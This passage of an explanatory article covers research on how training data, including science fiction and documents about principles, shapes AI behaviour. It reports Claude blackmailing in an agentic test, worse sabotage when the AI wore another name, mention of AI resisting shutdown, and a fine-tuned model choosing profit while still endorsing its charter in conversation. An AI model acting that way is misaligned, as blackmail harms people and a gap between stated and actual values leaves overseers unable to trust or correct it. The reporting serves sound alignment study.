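One of their smaller experiments suggests fiction may matter less than other writing. They trained some models on long stories with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The stories worked much less well than the documents about specific dilemmas. The researchers point out that much of a story is scenery and plot, and that their documents were more like the test questions. The same might be true of frightening stories, in which case an article explaining why an AI would resist a shutdown could influence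 a model more than a film in which an AI resists one.

The tests also measured only which answers the models chose from a list. The models were too small to carry out a long task, so the experiment can't show whether they would have deceived or blackmailed anyone.

### Anthropic blames gaps in training as well as science fiction

In May 2026, Anthropic gave its own explanation for the blackmail in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The post mainly attributes the behaviour to training that failed to cover the situation, rather than training that accidentally rewarded it. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas in the test the model could use software tools and act on its own. Anthropic's shorter version of the post, which has the same title, adds that when the company ran a reduced form of this training on a smaller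 model, the bad behaviour fell only slightly before levelling off.

Kutasov and colleagues think that, without relevant training, Claude treated the test as the opening of a drama and did what it expected an AI character to do. They write that it "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction. In a related sabotage test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were playing somebody else.

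Anthropic then trained models on invented stories about AIs that follow its principles. The stories weren't about blackmail, but they reduced bad behaviour in the tests. Training on the stories together with documents explaining the principles cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Fiction worked better here than it did for Tice and colleagues, perhaps because Anthropic used more capable models.

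The press simplified Anthropic's claim. The headline *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026) leaves out the gaps in safety training, which the company considered the main cause. Anthropic's experiments show that good stories helped, but they don't prove that science fiction contributed to the blackmail, because a remedy can work without revealing the cause of a problem. To test the claim directly, the company would have had to train a model without the science fiction and see whether it still resorted to blackmail.

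Researchers made the scenario in the blackmail test dramatic so that policymakers would take notice. If Kutasov and colleagues are right, the drama may have been part of what made the model misbehave. In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, Finn (2026) worries that a model might fall back on make-believe in this way, because people have given it thousands of frightening stories about AI to draw on.

### Doubts about how long the lessons last

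Two later studies give reasons not to rely on stories and documents alone. In the first, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues invented a world in which an AI assigns ships to trade routes. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter of fair rules, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter was also the most profitable choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2 per cent) changed to favour profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13 per cent.

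In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a model on about 3,000 documents to make it more compassionate towards animals. It scored 77 per cent on their test, compared with 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and answers, but the advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

These results don't necessarily contradict Tice and colleagues, who trained their model on millions of documents about good behaviour and then gave it post-training that was mostly about other things. Baines and colleagues deliberately included examples that conflicted with the values taught earlier. They also say their methods may not match those of the leading companies. But developers can't be sure that every later example will be consistent with the values they taught first.

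If a small amount of later training can undo what a model has learned from good documents, it might also undo what the model has learned from stories about Skynet. That could make frightening fiction less dangerous, but neither study tested this.

Baines and colleagues also found that developers might not notice the change. After exposure to the 2 per cent of conflicting examples, their model chose profit in most cases, but in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.
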